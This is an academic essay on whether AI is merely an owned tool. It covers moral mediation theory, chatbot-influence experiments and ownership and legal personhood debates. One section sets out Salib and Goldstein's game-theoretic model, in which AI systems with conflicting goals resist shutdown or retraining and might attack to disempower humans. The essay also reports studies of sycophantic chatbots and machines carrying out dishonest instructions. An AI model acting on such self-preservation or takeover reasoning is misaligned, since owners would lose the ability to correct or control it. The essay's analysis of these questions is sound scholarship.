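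It is less clear that ultrasound changes anybody's ends. Verbeek cites a newspaper report that the 20-week scan seemed to have led to more abortions for less serious defects such as a cleft lip. If so, some women ended pregnancies that they would otherwise have continued. But the scan may only have let them act on a wish they would have had anyway if they had known about the defect. A defender of the passivity claim can also point out that people in the Dutch health service created the choice by deciding to offer the scan to everyone.

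The case shows that a device can give its users a responsibility they did not ask for and cannot entirely refuse. The scanner bears none of that responsibility, since it has no decision to make and nobody blames it for a miscarriage. Verbeek's main improvement on Latour is that he can describe a large moral influence without dividing the blame between a couple and a machine.

### Peterson and Spahn's weaker neutrality

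Verbeek nevertheless wrote that moral agency is "distributed over both humans and technological artifacts", and this is what Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, set out to refute. They find three premises behind it:

- Technologies actively shape how people live in the world.
- Humans and technologies no longer have a separate existence.
- Technologies have intentionality.

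They reject all three. They agree that technologies affect people, often in ways that are hard to foresee, but say that the active party is the designer or inventor who decides to make or sell the thing. On separate existence, they point out that many people's moral opinions depend partly on what the Pope says, yet nobody concludes that those people and the Pope don't exist separately. On intentionality, they reply that a man-made path through an Alpine valley also promotes a particular use without having any intentions.

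These are good reasons to deny that an ultrasound scanner is an agent, but they do not support the claim that technologies are passive. When Peterson and Spahn call technologies passive, they mean that a technology does nothing independently of the people who made it. A thing can be passive in that sense and still change what its user wants, as a novel can. Peterson and Spahn also grant that technologies tend to influence how people behave. It is harder to call the designer the active party in a conversation with a chatbot, because no designer wrote the replies, although somebody did decide to release the chatbot.

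They defend what they call the Weak Neutrality Thesis instead of Verbeek's view. According to this thesis, an artefact is never a moral agent and is never morally responsible for its effects, but it sometimes affects the moral evaluation of an action. They reject the strong version, which holds that an artefact never affects that evaluation.

In their example, a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, intending to set off a small atomic bomb and kill ten million people. They die if the bomb is in the suitcase, but nothing happens if the suitcase is empty. The terrorist makes the same movement with the same intention in both cases, but anyone who gives consequences some moral weight will judge the two acts differently. The only difference is the presence of an artefact, so artefacts can affect moral evaluation.

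The example counts against strong neutrality even for people who think pressing the button is wicked either way, as long as they think it is worse when people die. But it has no bearing on mediation. The terrorist wants the same thing in both cases, and the bomb affects only what happens after he has decided, whereas ultrasound affects parents before they decide.

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers offered a middle position that fits ultrasound better. They hold that artefacts change people's "action schemes", meaning the actions open to someone and how attractive each one is. For instance, a mobile phone lets a traveller ring her family from a remote place, and so may give her a reason to keep in touch that she did not have before. Verbeek gives a similar example, anaesthesia, which he takes from the philosopher Gerard de Vries. Critics condemned anaesthesia on moral and theological grounds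 when doctors first used it, but today it would be very wrong for a surgeon to operate without it.

Peterson and Spahn object that Illies and Meijers also call a situation morally better merely because it contains a good option, even if nobody takes it. They argue that if the Nazis had had a less cruel gas and not used it, having it would have made nothing better. This is a fair objection to judging whole situations that way, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that people's obligations can change when they become able to do something new. A surgeon in 1800 and a surgeon today may care equally about their patients' pain, yet only the modern one has a duty to prevent it. Much of what Verbeek says about the parents can be described this way, without assuming that their ends change or that the scanner has agency.

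### Does "the morality of things" mislead?

Peterson criticized Verbeek again, this time alone, in a 2012 symposium on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology*. Selinger introduces the exchange in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. Verbeek had attributed a kind of intentionality to thermometers and binoculars because they help shape people's experience. Peterson answered that the Matterhorn also does this, since it gives climbers experiences they could not have elsewhere, and nobody thinks that mountains matter to ethics for that reason. He also found it puzzling that Verbeek located the agency behind a shooting in the man and the gun together while insisting that the man remained responsible, because this seemed to give one act two agents.

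Ibo van de Poel, who also took part, suspected the fallacy of assuming that a part has the properties of the whole. I can think, and my leg is part of me, but my leg cannot think. Similarly, a gun may be part of something that acts and still not be an agent itself.

Verbeek replied that he had never meant to call things moral agents. Things do not have moral agency, he wrote, but neither do humans on their own, because moral decisions come out of the interaction between people and things. He distanced himself from Latour's symmetrical treatment of the two and said that the distinction between them remains very relevant. People can take responsibility for how technology affects them, and he thinks freedom consists in doing so rather than in escaping its influence. Expectant parents, for example, can use a scan only to find out when the baby is due, refuse it, or deliberately choose to have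 every test.

His answer about the mountain partly succeeds. He argued that nobody intended ultrasound to change abortion practice, so the intentions behind it cannot fully explain its moral importance. He added that once people recognise its influence, designers and hospitals can do something about it. This distinguishes a scanner from the Matterhorn, which nobody can redesign. But the difference is in what people can do about each, which gives no reason to describe the scanner's contribution as a form of agency.

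The subtitle of Verbeek's book includes the phrase "the Morality of Things", and critics, some of them sympathetic, complain that such phrases suggest that things have a moral standing like a person's. His wording has varied. In 2005 he wrote that things have no intentions and nobody can hold them responsible. In 2008 he wrote that agency was distributed over humans and artefacts, and in Selinger's symposium that things do not have moral agency. These statements may all express one idea, but a reader could reasonably find two different ideas in them.

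The complaint is justified, and Verbeek could meet it with little change to his view. The title of Brey (2014), *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, suggests an alternative: a scan can be a factor in the parents' decision without making the decision itself. Peterson and Spahn could accept this, but it still conflicts with the passivity claim if the factor changes what people want.

### Experiments with chatbots

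Latour and Verbeek argue from examples, and an opponent can always say that the user had the same goals all along. Experimenters can test that objection by giving similar people different tools and comparing the results.

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for doing so and sometimes against. Each of 767 Americans then read one of these answers and judged one of two versions of the dilemma. In one, someone could save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it would kill one. In the other, he had to push a stranger off a bridge to save the five.

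The advice influenced people's judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. It had an effect even when the researchers told people that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% of the participants thought they would have made the same judgement without it.

The experiment used a chatbot from December 2022, and developers have changed their products a great deal since. It is also limited evidence that a chatbot can change people's ends. Most people already want to save lives and are reluctant to kill, and these two concerns conflict in the bridge dilemma. An argument can change which concern decides the case without giving anyone a new concern.

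Nils Köbis and colleagues studied conduct as well as judgement in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they made the report themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine by choosing a goal for it, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest. Far more people were honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules, because cheating then required them to spell out the lie.

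The effect is very large, but it is a poor example of a tool changing its user's ends. The participants wanted money in every condition. The vague instruction let them get it without telling anybody to cheat, and perhaps without quite admitting to themselves that they had. The machine gave them a means and an excuse. A defender of the passivity claim can accept this, though they may find it no less troubling than a change of ends.

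In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, about 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

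Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. They also compared two chatbots, so some of the difference may come from the critical one making people more willing to apologise. Still, the result fits the definition of moral mediation closely, because the participants changed their minds about what they were responsible for. It is less clear whether their ends changed. For example, a woman who wants to keep her friend, but now believes the friend should apologise first, has the same end as before and a new belief about who is at fault.

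### A short-lived change in values

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026), the study that comes closest to measuring ends, Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested whether a conversation with a chatbot changes which values people put first, even when the chatbot recommends nothing. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Participants completed three rounds. In each round, they read a real dilemma posted online, wrote advice for the person who had posted it and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

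Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a person had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city, although their partner liked where they lived. In another, a 23-year-old man had signed a tenancy two hours from home but did most of the caring for a sibling with a learning disability.

The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, three groups talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The fourth group read a fixed text, also written by AI, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

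The questionnaire asked people how much they resembled the person in each of 19 short descriptions, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). It follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts values into four broad groups: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST). Self-enhancement includes achievement and power, while self-transcendence includes concern for other people. Someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3, so the researchers subtracted each person's own average rating. They then calculated

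personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

where the weights are the numbers of descriptions in each group. A score of zero means that a person gives equal weight to personal and social values. To isolate the effect of the conversation, the researchers took the change in each chatbot group's score between the first and second rounds and subtracted the change in the reading group's score.

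Personal focus rose more in the chatbot groups than in the reading group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These are effects of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. Nearly all of the change came from self-enhancement, meaning that people came to rate their own success more highly. Their unadjusted ratings for self-transcendence, which reflect concern for others, barely moved.

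In the third round, which took about six minutes, nobody used a chatbot, and the differences from the reading group shrank to between −0.06 and +0.08, indistinguishable from zero. However, people who had used a chatbot earlier now varied less than the reading group in how sharply they ranked their values, although they had not moved towards a common ranking.

The conversations also affected what people wrote. The vocabulary in their advice overlapped more with their own chatbot's messages than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma, by about 5 to 7 percentage points. How much they liked the chatbot did not predict how far their values moved, so whether a user likes a system may be a poor guide to its influence.

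The chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second round, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of conversation from the effect of extra time. They also did not score which side people's advice took, so nobody knows whether the change in values led anyone to recommend the better-paid job.

Psychologists distinguish between a person's lasting order of values, which usually changes over years, and the values that are active during a particular decision. The study found a change only in the active values. A defender of the passivity claim could reasonably say that the participants kept their existing ends and that the conversation only made some of them more prominent for a few minutes. But a few minutes can be long enough to affect an important decision. If the son signs a contract with a care home straight after talking to a chatbot, his priorities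 returning to normal later that day will not help his father.

Longer-lasting effects seem to occur only when someone intends them. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to change people's moral judgements. Five-minute chats with it changed those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

### Would a book or a friend do the same?

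Much of this influence is not unique to AI. A review of 25 experiments in which researchers tried to change people's values found small to medium effects, about the size of those in the 2026 study. Some of those researchers only asked people to think about their reasons for holding a value. The effect of one half-hour exercise was still detectable four weeks later. In the trolley experiment, Krügel and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a moral adviser, without mentioning a chatbot, and those participants also followed it. A friend who argued as well as ChatGPT would presumably have had a similar effect.

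In other respects the comparison favours the friend. When Köbis and colleagues let people give written instructions to either a human or a machine, the participants did not consistently ask for more cheating from the machine than from the human. But the machines carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the humans did. Someone who wants to cheat through another person has to find someone willing. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people were less ready than chatbots to tell someone that he had behaved well, though some friends would.

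The reading group in the study by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of a book. Its members' values moved only about a third as far as those of the chatbot groups, and in a different direction. Another experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite found that an interactive writing assistant changed people's attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text. A conversation may well affect people in a way that a page does not. But neither experiment shows that a conversation with a person would have less effect than one with a chatbot, since none of the 200 participants discussed their dilemma with a person.

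If books count as tools, the passivity claim is therefore false as a generalization. People write some books to change what readers care about, and sometimes they succeed. A critic who wants to show that AI differs from other tools needs more than evidence of influence. One possible difference is how many people receive the same influence at once. A friend's bad advice usually affects one family, and another friend may contradict it. In the 2026 study, by contrast, one model's replies to different people about the same dilemma were very similar, although the people's messages varied much more. Models from three competing companies also moved people's values in nearly the same direction.

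A bestseller also reaches millions with the same words. But a man who reads a sermon on honouring his father, or asks his priest about care homes, knows roughly what the writer or priest wants of him and can allow for it. The people who talked to a chatbot in the 2026 study had no such warning. The researchers had told the models not to promote any value, and there is no evidence that the companies meant to make anyone more ambitious.

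## Does ownership require AI to be neutral, predictable or passive?

A company still owns its chatbot even if the chatbot accidentally makes people a little more ambitious. Some critics of instrumentalism think that systems which carry values, do things nobody intended and change what their users want no longer fit the category of property. The European Parliament came close to this conclusion in the preamble to a 2017 resolution on robots. It held that the more autonomous robots are, the less people can regard them as simple tools of their makers, owners or users, and it asked whether the law needed a new category for them.

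The inference also needs the premise that nobody can rightly own a thing with these features. Whether that premise is plausible depends on what ownership involves.

### The bundle of rights

Lawyers usually describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights and duties. The best-known list comes from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who set out eleven elements in his 1961 essay "Ownership". A company that has trained a language model normally has all of them:

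- It may possess the model, by keeping the file on its own computers.
- It may use the model.
- It may manage the model, by deciding who else can use it and how.
- It may keep the income, such as subscription fees.
- It may sell, alter or destroy the model.
- Nobody may take the model away without its consent, with a few exceptions.
- It may pass the model on to a successor.
- Its ownership has no end date.
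- It must not use the model in ways that harm others.
- Its creditors may seize the model if it does not pay its debts.
- Any rights it has licensed to others return to it when the licence ends.

Honoré thought that the whole list was enough to make someone an owner, but that no single element was necessary. For example, a person can own a historic house they may not demolish, or a field the public may walk across.

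Schröder's *Robots and Rights* uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's division of rights into privileges, claims, powers and immunities. The company's freedom to run its model is a privilege. The company also has a claim that others not copy the model without permission, a power to give that permission, and an immunity that prevents a rival from giving it on the company's behalf. All four are relations between the company and other people. A fact about the model, such as a bias against carers, can affect these rights only if some further principle connects that fact to them.

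The law also distinguishes persons from the things they can own. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) explains that most legal systems recognise natural persons (human beings) and juridical persons, such as companies, which have whatever rights and duties the law gives them. AI systems are neither, so the law treats them as things. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that an owner may therefore copy, constrain, modify or destroy an AI system at will, and that the law will stop outsiders from interfering.

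### A monument, a dog and a newspaper

In 1895 admirers of the slave trader Edward Colston put up a statue of him in Bristol. It honours him whoever owns it, so it is highly value-laden. Protesters threw it into the harbour in 2020, and the city council, which owned it, retrieved it and later put it in a museum. Many people had wanted the council to remove the statue years earlier, which was a reasonable demand only because the council had a right to move it.

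Unpredictability doesn't rule out ownership either. A farmer still owns her sheepdog after it unexpectedly rounds up her grandchildren. The law in many countries makes keepers pay for harm they did not foresee their animals causing, which would make little sense if an animal's unexpected behaviour ended their ownership.

People buy and sell newspapers, which influence what their readers think and care about. In 2024 Britain barred foreign governments from owning its newspapers, after a fund backed by Abu Dhabi tried to buy the *Telegraph*, though it later allowed them small stakes. Legislators concluded that the paper's influence made it important who owned it, but they still treated it as something that could be owned.

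Journalists do a newspaper's persuading, and nobody owns them. A chatbot does the journalists' work as well as the paper's, so a critic may object that owning a chatbot is not like owning a newspaper. But the reason nobody may own a journalist is that she is a person, and that would be true even if readers ignored everything she wrote.

So each of the three objections supports a demand on AI's owners. If a hiring program penalises carers, the owner should fix or withdraw it. If a model behaves unexpectedly, the owner should test and monitor it. If a model influences millions of people, governments have a reason to limit who may own it and on what terms.

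### Combining the features

A better answer from critics is that AI combines all three features. The combination could rule out ownership even if no single feature does, just as two harmless chemicals can make a poison.

But a slot machine also has all three, at least to some degree. Its makers designed it to favour the casino and to keep people playing. Nobody can predict the next spin. A man who starts out spending £10 for an evening's fun may, after some months, want to keep playing more than he wants to pay his rent. The casino owns the machine, and the harm it does is a reason to restrict or ban it, but no one thinks it has stopped being property.

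The comparison with a slot machine is imperfect because the machine is unpredictable only within fixed odds, which its maker knows. A learning system can acquire a bias without anyone knowing and pass it on to users in conversations nobody else reads. The features then make each other worse, because the owner cannot correct an influence he has not noticed. But if the combination matters for this reason, the critic is really objecting to the owner's lack of control.

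### Does an owner need control?

Property law gives this objection some support, because ownership of a wild animal can depend on control. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court held that chasing a fox did not make it the hunter's property. He had to kill it or otherwise bring it under his control. Under the traditional rule, a captor also loses ownership of a wild animal if it escapes and returns to its natural liberty.

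But the rule applies only to wild animals. A person still owns a stolen car, and a farmer still owns a cow that has wandered onto the moor. A language model is more like the car, because its developer made it rather than caught it. If a model copied itself onto strangers' computers and its developer could not get the copies back, the developer's legal rights would be intact but of little use.

A rule that ended his ownership at that point would also achieve little, because it might seem to end his duties too. England's Animals Act 1971 avoids this problem. If a tiger escapes and its keeper ceases to own it, he still counts as its keeper for liability until someone else becomes its keeper. The law can therefore separate responsibility from ownership by holding the person who had control responsible for the consequences of losing it.

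A critic could instead object on moral grounds that nobody should own what they cannot control. That is often right, and it is why many places forbid people to keep tigers at home. It may also be a good reason to forbid companies to build certain AI systems. But the objection would apply equally to a tiger and to a virus in a laboratory freezer, so it cannot show that AI in particular is not property.

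### What moral patienthood would change

Moral patienthood would be a better reason to reject the ownership claim. If people owed an AI system something for its own sake, the second half of that claim would be false. Philosophers disagree about which property makes a being a moral patient. Salib and Goldstein mention consciousness, the capacity for pleasure and pain, and having goals or desires.

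Even then, someone might own the system in a reduced sense. Dogs are moral patients, and people own them, though the law forbids owners to treat them cruelly. In Honoré's terms, owners keep most of the bundle but lose the freedom to treat the animal however they like. To rule out ownership altogether, a critic would have to show that the system has the same kind of claim to run its own life that a human being has, or that owning dogs is wrong too.

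The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, imagines future AI systems that matter morally, are about as sophisticated as people and want only to serve. They are happy, nobody coerces them, and they could leave at any time but never will. He argues that creating them would still be wrong, other things being equal, because autonomy means governing oneself, and a being whose every aim comes from somebody else's wishes does not govern itself. He compares such a being to the wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants, but unlike the AI systems, she has some desires of her own.

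Bales does not think the wrong lies in ownership, because the servants he describes would go on serving even if nobody owned them, so freeing them would not help. His argument rests on two disputed assumptions: that a person's autonomy depends partly on her relations with other people, and that it depends on how she came to have her desires. A critic who rejects the second may reply that a servant who has had these desires from the start has lost nothing.

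Whether or not Bales is right, his example shows that the three earlier objections have little to do with patienthood. The willing servant does what its designers intended and takes its goals from its users. Bales is worried because it fully satisfies the control claim and nearly satisfies the passivity claim.

### The strategic argument against ownership

Salib and Goldstein would give up full ownership of some AI systems for a different reason, which does not depend on whether those systems can suffer. They are concerned with systems that can plan strategically, are roughly as capable as people and have goals that conflict with their owners' goals. They note that GPT-4 was not one of these, because people could simply turn it off.

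Under present law, the owner of such a system has a strong incentive to replace it. A system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less to him than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system, for its part, cannot achieve its goals if the owner deletes or retrains it. It cannot make a deal with him, because he may break his promise without penalty and take whatever it earns. Salib and Goldstein therefore model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the system down or retraining it. An AI attack is any attempt to disempower people. They use illustrative payoffs, with the AIs' given first in each cell here:

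| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in either case, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if they ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

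Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein next consider a right not to be deleted, which leaves owners free to make the system work for them. An obedient AI would then fare better. If it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500, neither side does better by changing its choice. But if a successful attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have only 3,999 to divide. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, so no division satisfies both. Humans might also withdraw the right later, and the AIs would know that.

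They propose instead that the law let such systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. An AI could then design a vaccine, for instance, in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each exchange gives each side 3 units, and the two sides can keep trading indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking. They point out that companies already have these rights and also have goals that differ from their customers'.

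### Would trade keep the peace?

Under Salib and Goldstein's own payoffs, cooperation is not the dominant strategy once AIs have contract rights, although they describe it as one. If one player attacks, the other still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains stable. Trading is better only for a player who is confident enough that the other will trade too.

How confident depends on what trade is worth. Let T be its total long-run value to each player, and p the probability that the other player trades. Trading then yields pT on average, and attacking yields 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is better when

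p > 1,000 / (T − 4,000)

If T is 6,000, each side must think the other is more likely than not to trade. If T is 10,000, a probability of just over one in six is enough. Contract rights could therefore make peace possible, but mutual suspicion could still lead to conflict.

The figure of 1,667 exchanges also holds only if a gain far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only if the discounting is slight. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade adds up to only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 units. To exceed 5,000, the loss per exchange must be below 0.06%. A small risk at each exchange that humans will cancel the AIs' rights has the same effect. If exchanges are very frequent, the loss per exchange might still be small enough, but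 the argument then depends on how the gains from trade compare with the gains from an attack, which nobody knows.

Trade also requires people to have something to sell, and here Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or inspect 20 bridges, while a person can produce one design or inspect five bridges. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each bridge it inspects, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. Both therefore gain if the person inspects a bridge for the AI in return for one design.

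This shows that trade can benefit an AI that is better than people at everything, but not that the AI would gain more from people's labour than from taking the land and energy they use. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labour loses its value to AIs, and that a sufficiently powerful system might need nothing from people. Property could help a system reach that point, and an AI might trade peacefully only until it was strong enough to win a conflict. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an analysis of American legislation, raises the possibility that legal personhood would let AI systems accumulate resources and concentrate power, but takes no firm position.

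The strategic argument is therefore a serious reason to study other legal arrangements, but the model is too simple to justify adopting one. It is also a better argument against ownership than the argument from surprise, because it concerns trouble caused by the owner's rights. If an AI could keep its earnings and sue over its own destruction, its owner would lack two important elements of Honoré's bundle. But people would make that change for their own safety, and it would not imply that they owed the AI anything for its own sake.

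### Electronic persons

In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission did not propose such a status. In 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

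In 2017, Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, responded to the idea. They accepted that lawmakers could make robots legal persons, since legal personality is a useful fiction and can include some rights and duties without the rest. India has given legal personality to temples, and New Zealand to a river. But the three objected that people would use electronic persons to escape liability.

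They pointed to the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up as a separate legal person. When the price of tin collapsed in the 1980s, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but the House of Lords held that the states were not liable. A company could similarly have a robot do its riskiest work. Once the robot's account was empty, the people it injured would get nothing, and a court could hardly imprison it. Courts sometimes disregard a company's separate personality and pursue the people behind it, but rarely, and an autonomous robot might have nobody directing it.

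If each robot had to carry insurance, the insurance would pay any compensation and the robot's legal personality would be a mere formality, as Chesterman observes of payments from a central fund. Lawmakers can require insurance for a thing, as they do for cars. Chesterman also thinks that gaps in accountability are "often overstated", and notes that trading programs already make contracts on behalf of their owners without being persons.

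The objection is strong against the Parliament's proposal, which would have created electronic persons to compensate victims. It is less clearly decisive against Salib and Goldstein, who argue that an AI that owns property has something to lose, so the law could enforce duties against it. Schmitz and Bryson have since argued that penalties cannot reliably deter a machine, because whoever controls it can remove its response to penalties. But Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AI systems that people do not fully control. Whether a fine would deter such a system depends on its goals, since it might ignore the fine if it did not value its property.

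### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or do something similar. At least four states have enacted such laws: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026.

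Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026 (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026), and a state Senate committee had approved it by 20 April. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told a reporter that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer. Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in August. In Missouri, the White House intervened against a bill to ban both AI personhood and harmful deepfake videos, according to The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*.

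Legislators have given several reasons for these measures, none of which requires AI to be neutral, predictable or passive. Some fear that companies will blame their software for accidents, which is also Bryson's concern. The sponsor of Ohio's measure appealed to the religious belief that human beings are made in God's image. In Washington state, a legislator introduced a bill to deny legal personhood to many nonhuman things, including AI and the weather, three months after voters in the city of Everett had given a river legal rights.

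A legislature can decide whether AI systems may sue, own property or marry, because legal personality is whatever the law makes it. But Ohio's bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient, as Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, and a legislature has no power to make that true. American law protects dogs from cruelty because they can suffer, even though it does not treat them as persons. A state that had only denied AI personhood could later protect AI systems in the same way if it had reason to, but one that had declared them nonsentient would first have to withdraw the declaration. Ohio's bill would also prohibit AI systems from owning property, which would rule out the trade that Salib and Goldstein recommend.

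In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that such laws close the question permanently, and suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes. But somebody has to propose repeal, and Rost gives an example that suggests people may stop raising the question. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. Although Congress did not ban research on gun violence, funding for that research fell by 96%.

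## Which versions of the tool view survive?

The Oklahoma legislator who compared AI to a hammer meant that nobody owes it any rights. Other people who call AI a tool mean something else, and several openly deny that it is neutral, that people control it, or that it is passive. Applying their views to the same case makes the differences easier to see.

Nora lent her brother Daniel £2,000, and he has stopped answering her messages. She asks a chatbot to help her write a polite reminder. Over a week of conversations its replies grow more sympathetic, and it eventually advises her to cut Daniel off. She blocks his number. He had lost his job and was too ashamed to tell her. The company that runs the chatbot had instructed it to be supportive and had never considered disputes between siblings. Researchers later find that when users describe ordinary family quarrels, this chatbot recommends ending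 contact three times as often as family counsellors do.

All three objections apply to this invented case. The chatbot favours any user's peace of mind over their family ties, though nobody intended it to. Nora only wanted her money back, but she now thinks she owes her brother nothing.

### Does Bryson inherit Pitt's difficulties?

Pitt would trace every value in the case to a person. The company's staff wanted a supportive product, strangers wrote the posts about difficult relatives that the chatbot learned from, and Nora blocked the number. Some critics think that Bryson's view, which Gunkel calls Instrumentalism 2.0, has the same difficulties as Pitt's. Bryson puts robots in the same class of property as toasters. The critics argue that AI systems take on values whether or not anyone intends it, so treating them as neutral instruments is a mistake.

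The researchers' verdict holds only if Bryson's argument relies on the neutrality claim, and it doesn't. She can agree with them that the chatbot itself leans towards ending contact. For her, that leaning is a product defect, and the company that released the product should answer for it. The comparison with a toaster is about who owns the product and who is liable if it goes wrong, and a defective product can still be owned.

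The critics would be right about anyone who inferred from the company's ownership of the chatbot that only Nora's use of it can be good or bad. A lawyer for the company might well argue this if Daniel complained. The critics would also be right that Bryson's theory of ownership doesn't explain how the chatbot came to favour estrangement. The theory is incomplete but not false, and she has to use other work to explain the chatbot's preference, such as the study of word statistics that she co-wrote.

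Peterson and Spahn's weak neutrality falls between Pitt's view and Bryson's. It lets them take the advice into account when they judge what Nora did, and many people would blame her less than a sister who blocked her brother on a whim. Peterson and Spahn would still deny that the chatbot is responsible, and their thesis does not explain why Nora changed her mind.

### Is human exceptionalism a mistake?

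Johnson would find three kinds of intentionality behind the estrangement (the designers', Nora's and the chatbot's) but would blame only people for it. Gunkel objects that her theory, though complex, still protects human exceptionalism, because only human beings are legitimate moral agents in it.

This description is accurate, but whether it is also a criticism depends on Johnson's reason. She denies agency to computers because they have no mental states and so cannot intend anything. A visitor from another planet who kept promises and felt remorse would pass that test, but would fail one based on belonging to the human species. A rule is not a prejudice merely because only one group meets it at present. For example, only human beings can testify in court about what they saw, and that does not make the rule unfair. Johnson's reason does not, however, exclude every future computer from agency.

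Gunkel has a deeper reason for the charge. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) reject the usual test of a being's moral standing, which is whether it has some property such as consciousness, and would look instead at relationships, interactions and context. So even a correct list of what computers lack would not satisfy Gunkel. But his approach concerns who is a moral patient, while Johnson's claim concerns who is a moral agent. Someone who shares Gunkel's approach could think Nora owes her chatbot some courtesy after all those evenings and still agree that it cannot answer to Daniel.

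The charge draws much of its force from history. Gunkel has pointed out that people denied rights to slaves, women, children and foreigners by defining them as less than human. Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, find it insulting to compare robots with these groups. They argue that people now condemn that treatment because it used human beings as instruments, much as one uses a machine, so listing women and slaves alongside robots demeans the women and slaves. They also object to Mark Coeckelbergh's remark that "we" have emancipated slaves and women, which sounds to them like a white Western man taking the credit. They write that if this makes their view anthropocentric, they intend it to be.

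They answer the insult better than the argument. Gunkel could reply that he is only warning that confident people have drawn the line in the wrong place before. That is a good reason to check where the line falls, but it isn't evidence that a chatbot is on the wrong side, because people have also been right to deny rights to objects such as spoons and umbrellas. To find out whether an exclusion resembles the mistaken ones, we have to ask what the excluded beings are like, and the answer will probably involve the properties that Gunkel wants to do without.

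### Machines that mediate but have no rights

Birhane and van Dijk accept that machines shape what people perceive and do, and treat this as a reason to deny machines rights. On their account, being human means living through a body, among other people and the things people have made. A blind person's cane extends her body in the sense that it becomes part of how she moves about, but it has no life of its own to which rights could belong. They think the same is true of robots, and they reject Latour's equal treatment of people and things.

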